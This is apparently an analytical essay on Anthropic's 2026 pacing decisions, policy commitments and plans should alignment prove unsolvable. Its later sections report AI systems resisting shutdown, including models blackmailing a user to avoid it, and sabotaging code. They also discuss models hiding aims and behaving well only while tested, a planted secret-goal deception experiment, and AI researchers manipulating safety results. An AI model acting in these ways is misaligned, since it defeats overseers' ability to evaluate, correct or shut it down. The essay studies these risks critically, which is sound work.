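The timing also meant that Anthropic lost less ground to competitors by being careful. While it was repairing its training environments, its closest rival was doing much the same, so neither could take full advantage of the other's pause. In the summer of 2026, it was only partly true that competitors would carry on if Anthropic stopped, which is Anthropic's main argument against stopping.

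### November: a late training run and a separate hold on releases

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. News coverage led many readers to think that Anthropic had paused a release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a paused release, then reports that the company had pushed back training.

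Anthropic did both, but to different models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, lists the steps separately:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model.
- It pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models.

The six-week figure applies only to the delayed start. That model does not exist yet, but starting late will presumably delay its launch too. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the release hold to safeguards against misuse that were not strong enough. Tech Trenches adds that the hold covers some newer models and lasts until the classifiers improve.

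Customers would hardly have noticed the delay, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. Smaller-scale pretraining research continues, so staff can keep looking for better methods while the large run is delayed. If they find some, the delayed model may be better than the one Anthropic would have started training in November, and the company will have lost less than six weeks of progress.

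Even so, six weeks is a real concession if Amodei is right about how close the race is. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, whom he puts 6 to 12 months behind.

### What Anthropic is doing with the time

The staff moves described earlier may outlast the delay. Nolan reports that employees who had already moved to safety and security will stay there indefinitely, and that several senior leaders are among the 100 or more now joining them. Those 100 are about 2% of the workforce, based on the LinkedIn headcount used earlier, but they come from the teams that build the models, where their absence should have a greater effect.

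Mathur gives the fullest account of the technical work. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Before adopting major new training methods, it is also checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

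The figure of 18,000 flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. Amodei considers it typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. If so, other companies have reason to search as hard, and it also means that Anthropic had been training and storing powerful models on systems with a great many unknown flaws.

The security work also has a commercial benefit. In the October prospectus, Anthropic explained the delay as protection against the theft of its weights and intellectual property. A company whose training methods are worth billions would want to protect them even if its models were harmless. The safety reason is still valid, since the same security measures keep a dangerous model from criminals, but the commercial benefit makes this delay easier for shareholders to accept than one spent only on alignment.

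### Did the policy require the November delay?

The evidence suggests that the pause was discretionary. Amodei presented the higher standard as the company's own recent decision and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. In the introduction to the same essay, he described the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards following the law he proposes, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". If Anthropic still hopes to formalise these steps, its existing policy presumably did not already require them.

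The dates fit this reading. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October and announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Its decision to delay therefore came at least two weeks before it publicly made the finding that could have required it to delay.

That isn't conclusive, because the duty can also apply when a highly capable model is imminent. But for the duty to apply, one of the two competitor conditions in Appendix A would also have had to hold. Anthropic hasn't publicly claimed that either did, and a clear lead is hard to believe if the race is as close as Amodei thinks.

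The hold on releases might be more closely connected to the policy. Anthropic has committed to maintaining ASL-3 protections, so it would have to delay a new model that had reached the basic weapons threshold if the model's classifiers fell short of that standard. But the reports refer only to "misuse", which could as easily mean hacking, and the policy has no such rule for hacking.

Some people suspected another motive. Nolan describes rumours that spread over the weekend before the essay, claiming that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company has not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims were overblown or mistaken. The training delay had already been in the prospectus for a month, so it can't have been a response to the rumours, but it could have been a response to an earlier discovery that led to them.

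Anthropic's October decision to demand better security before training seems only partly "proactive". Amodei said no new incident caused the delay, but the company had already had several accidents. It wrote in August that the July breaches had shown its cyber defences to be more urgent than it previously believed, and the October decision looks like a consequence of that lesson.

### What the prospectus said about pacing

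Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. That reading is hard to reconcile with the delay, which the same prospectus disclosed.

In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires governments and competitors to coordinate, with some way to verify that they comply. Anthropic says it already does the first and asks for help with the second. So Mowshowitz can be right about a sustained slowdown even though Anthropic was willing to slow down for six weeks on its own.

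The boundary between the two kinds is less clear. The delay will grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. At some point, perhaps after three months of internal delay, the company would lose its place near the front, and its leaders would presumably start to describe the delay as something nobody should do alone. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic also decides what "satisfied" means. In April, Anthropic was able to set strict exit criteria for its product teams. If it published equivalent criteria for the January run, without sensitive details, outsiders could judge whether it had met them, and an embedded evaluator could confirm the starting date.

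### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to develop future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help develop their successors.

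How much this wait slows research depends on how often new models arrive. If Anthropic finishes one every ten weeks, a two-week wait would mean its researchers use the previous model for capability work for two of those ten weeks, which is a minor inconvenience. With the 60 days that Amodei suggests as a legal minimum, they would use the older model for most of the period. A 90-day wait would be longer than the gap between models, so they would always be at least one generation behind.

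The two-week wait is also only about half the 30 days that the policy gives Anthropic to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, so such a model could start work on its successor before outsiders had read about the danger. The wait still gives staff longer to examine a model than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. The concern is fair, because much research could be either. A model that finds and fixes flawed training environments makes the next model better behaved, and probably more capable too. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches found no promise in the essay that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

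Amodei calls the wait an experiment. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy predates the wait by almost five months and does not include it, so Anthropic could drop the wait without amending the policy.

### A framework due in January

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes a framework on the pace of development, due on 15 January 2027. The framework could make decisions like the November delay more predictable if it sets out what Anthropic must know or have built before it starts a run, and who decides. It could also be a statement of principles with no such conditions.

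The framework's due date matters because pretraining is supposed to begin the same month. If Anthropic starts in the first two weeks of January, it will have made that decision before the framework that might have governed it is due. Anthropic could also publish the framework late without breaking its policy, because roadmap goals are not hard commitments. Readers could learn a lot about whether Anthropic intends to bind itself again by checking whether the framework contains the word "will" and what follows it.

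### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

These pauses are part of a larger argument about how Anthropic behaves when safety requires sacrifices. In October, Nathan Calvin listed evidence against the company, including the weakened policy, the separate compliance framework for California and the draft federal bill.

The bill is the most awkward item for Anthropic. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Two days after the full text became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should leave states free to go further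 in most areas and that regulators should be able to block models.

His reply to Calvin mostly listed sacrifices, such as the Mythos delay and the strict screening of biology questions. In his November essay, he repeated the general claim that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Others were not persuaded. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. Tech Trenches notes that the company's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising, but admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. The coincidence is weak evidence of that, because Anthropic launched a product or raised money in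 most months of 2026, so a warning on almost any date would have been close to one of these events.

thezvi gives a more balanced verdict, which is that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its hand forced in ways that outsiders can't easily see. The summer pauses probably belong partly in the last group. The November delay looks more like the first, although the security work was also good for business.

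Calvin and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Calvin mostly cites cases where Anthropic loosened or resisted rules that would bind it, while Amodei mostly cites choices it made when it could have done otherwise. A company can do both. The delays of 2026 add to Amodei's examples but don't address the cases Calvin cites. To answer him, Anthropic would have to accept a limit that still applied after its leaders changed their minds.

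## What Anthropic says it would do if alignment proves very hard

The delays of 2026 gave Anthropic time to solve problems it expected it could solve. Its leaders have also said several times what they would do if the central problem, alignment, turned out to have no solution. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six months before the first version of the policy, describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be.

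In the optimistic scenario, the methods of 2023 are already largely enough for alignment. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. The main dangers are deliberate misuse and social disruption, such as lost jobs. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", because people can't control or dictate values to a system that is broadly more capable than they are.

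Anthropic did not estimate how likely each scenario was. It wanted a portfolio of research that would be useful in all of them, and expected its work to make the most difference in the intermediate one.

In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic says it would gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act together to prevent dangerous AI. Much of the evidence would come from its own repeated failures to make models safe, which it could demonstrate to others using its methods for measuring safety.

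Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" scenario without defining it. Presumably alignment would be solvable in that scenario, but only with far more time. Anthropic said the response could be to put collective effort into safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime".

### Did Anthropic promise to stop its own work?

Anthropic came closest to promising to stop when it wrote that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". But this was part of its definition of the pessimistic scenario, and "we" most naturally means humanity. Anthropic promised to provide evidence and a warning, and mentioned halting only as something "our collective efforts" might achieve. It could hardly keep building AI while telling the world to stop, but it did not say that it would stop first or alone.

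The plan also gives Anthropic a reason to keep building for some time. Anthropic argued that if future large models are very dangerous, researchers will probably be able to prove this only by working with large models. This is reasonable, since governments are more likely to act on a demonstration than on a theory. But it means a company trying to show that advanced AI can't be made safe has to keep making AI more advanced until it has enough proof, and Anthropic did not say how much that would be.

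Anthropic was firmer elsewhere in the same essay, where it said it planned to commit to not developing models beyond a certain level of ability unless it could meet safety standards. Six months later, this plan became the pause commitment. If no method could ever have met the standards, the pause would never have ended, so the commitment implicitly covered the pessimistic scenario. That protection ended when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

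### From an alarm to "we would stop"

In June 2026, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, called for a system in which governments and AI developers could jointly decide to slow or temporarily pause AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), they compared the idea to the regulation of nuclear weapons but admitted that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The proposal resembles the collective action Anthropic had in mind in 2023, except that Clark and Favaro wanted the option to pause and did not call for a pause yet.

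In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and asked the industry to slow down, but added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered current models much more informative, and believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument assumes something like the intermediate scenario, in which time and effort solve the problem.

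In November, Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added to the third, in parentheses, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that one purpose of the six-week delay was better alignment work.

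Amodei's "We would stop" is more direct than anything in the 2023 plan because it concerns Anthropic's own work. But the condition is narrow. Read literally, it would not require Anthropic to stop if the company believed that safe AI was possible but that nobody would achieve it before dangerous systems arrived. That is roughly the near-pessimistic scenario, for which Anthropic once contemplated a halt. Amodei also doesn't say how much doubt would be enough to stop. If his confidence that safe AI was possible fell from 90% to 60%, he would still believe it was possible.

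The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". Under Amodei's version, the company continues until its leaders lose their belief.

His argument about authoritarian states is much weaker in the pessimistic scenario. If nobody can control a highly advanced AI system, a government that builds one first gains nothing it can use. But that government might not believe the warning, and its system could cause the same catastrophe. Anthropic's decision to stop would then matter mainly for its effect on other people's beliefs. A company that gave up its main business would at least be hard to accuse of exaggerating the danger to sell its products.

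### What would put the plan into effect

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no clause for discovering that alignment is unsolvable. The most relevant passages recommend that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. If alignment were unsolvable, that argument would become harder to make as models improved, although close monitoring and tight restrictions might support it for a while.

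Appendix A would require Anthropic to delay if it had a clear lead. If alignment were very hard, Anthropic might never be able to argue that it had contained the risk, so the delay would last until a rival caught up. Its duty to match careful competitors would never apply if alignment were unsolvable and no other method contained the danger, because no competitor could make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would therefore have no duty to delay after losing its lead, even though delay would matter most in this scenario.

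In the 2026 prospectus, Anthropic presented the same dangers as threats to its business. It warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes the filing as warning that models might "resist shutdown", and that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

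Neither the news reports on Anthropic's prospectus nor Mowshowitz's close reading of it mentions a plan to stop if alignment fails. A prospectus is an unlikely place for such a plan, because it is meant to warn investors about losses. Anthropic did say that its public purpose might lead it to abandon opportunities, which is broad enough to cover a permanent stop.

| Statement | What would lead Anthropic to stop | Evidence or threshold | Who decides |
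|---|---|---|---|
| *Core views*, March 2023 | Nothing specific; repeated failure of safety methods would lead to a warning | No measure of failure | Not named |
| Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | A highly capable model and a stated position of competitors | A threshold for automated research, but none for alignment proving unsolvable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes that safe AI is possible | None given with the statement | "We" |

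The decision would probably fall to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who already approve the Risk Reports, so Amodei would be one of the main judges of whether his own belief was wrong.

### Why the very hard case might look like the easy one

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It expected successful research to produce models that seemed aligned even on very hard tests. Such a model might be safe, or it might have aims of its own, recognise that it was being tested, and behave well until the test was over. Anthropic compared the problem to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, which is much harder than the reverse.

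Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding dangerous aims. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time. If a model with hidden aims recognises every test, it can also pass 95% of the time, so the chance stays at 20% after a pass. If it recognises only half the tests and fails the others, a pass lowers the chance to about 11%. The test is less useful the more often such a model recognises it. In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

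One response is to build a deceptive model on purpose and see whether safety methods can fix it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Evan Hubinger wanted to give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and check whether standard training removed the deception. Kaplan warned him that the deception might disappear because it is inefficient. Hubinger replied that the team then wouldn't know whether it had tried hard enough to create a deceptive model.

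Discouraging results are also ambiguous, because a model's misbehavior may come from a fault that engineers can repair or be an early sign that repairs will eventually stop working. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw "an achievable path to significant improvement" on the failures it had identified, and it may well be right. But a company in the pessimistic scenario could also find a flaw, repair it, see test scores recover and train a stronger model several times, though some of the repairs might only have taught the model to hide the flaw better.

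The people who interpret these results have reasons to prefer an optimistic reading. A researcher who calls a failure fixable can start fixing it, but one who calls it evidence that alignment is impossible has to persuade colleagues to give up their work, and often a lot of money. Researchers could choose the optimistic reading every time without anyone being dishonest.

The evidence might also come too late. *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher's outline of what success at AI safety would involve, describes a final phase in which models are broadly superhuman and act faster than people can follow. Adequate safeguards would probably exist by then only if AI had sped up safety research in the previous phase. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems doing such research might manipulate the results, so the company could be relying on research by AI systems to judge whether those same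 systems were safe.

Anthropic's main hope for telling a safe model from a deceptive one was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. It called this a "big, risky bet". Other methods seemed nearly incapable of making the distinction, whereas interpretability made the task "merely very difficult". *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that three and a half years later, Amodei acknowledged that researchers still understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

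### Would Anthropic notice, and then stop?

Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why Amodei thinks that, if it couldn't, he "would figure this out and then stop". He also argues that Amodei has to believe competence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front. If so, Amodei's promise would take effect only after he gave up the belief on which he founded the company.

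He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. This question is useful because it sets aside fear of authoritarian rivals as a reason not to pause. If Amodei still said no, his argument would depend on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be made safe.

Anthropic's best reply is that it looks hard for failures and publishes what it finds. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, some models, including Claude, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's funding of this research suggests that it wants to know about such failures.

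Anthropic also began publishing assessments of misalignment before its policy required them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from its models was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report alongside reviews by its own staff and by METR, and has since raised its estimate of the risk. thezvi was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but later credited them with revealing alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Embedded evaluators may find more, even without full access.

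This answers the doubt about whether Anthropic would notice problems fairly well, at least for failures that models display. It works much less well for a model that successfully hides its aims, and it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would stop. So far the company has been able to publish each piece of bad news and keep developing new models, and outsiders don't know what result would be bad enough to make it stop.

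Anthropic could say what evidence would make it take the pessimistic scenario much more seriously. For example, the same deceptive behaviour might return in three successive generations of models after repairs that had seemed to work, or researchers might find evidence of hidden plans inside a model that had passed every behavioural test. An outside evaluator could then judge whether either had happened. Any such list would be incomplete, and Karnofsky's doubts about specifying a pause in advance would apply to a rule that required Anthropic to stop automatically. They would apply less to a rule that required it to explain publicly why it still believed safe AI was possible.
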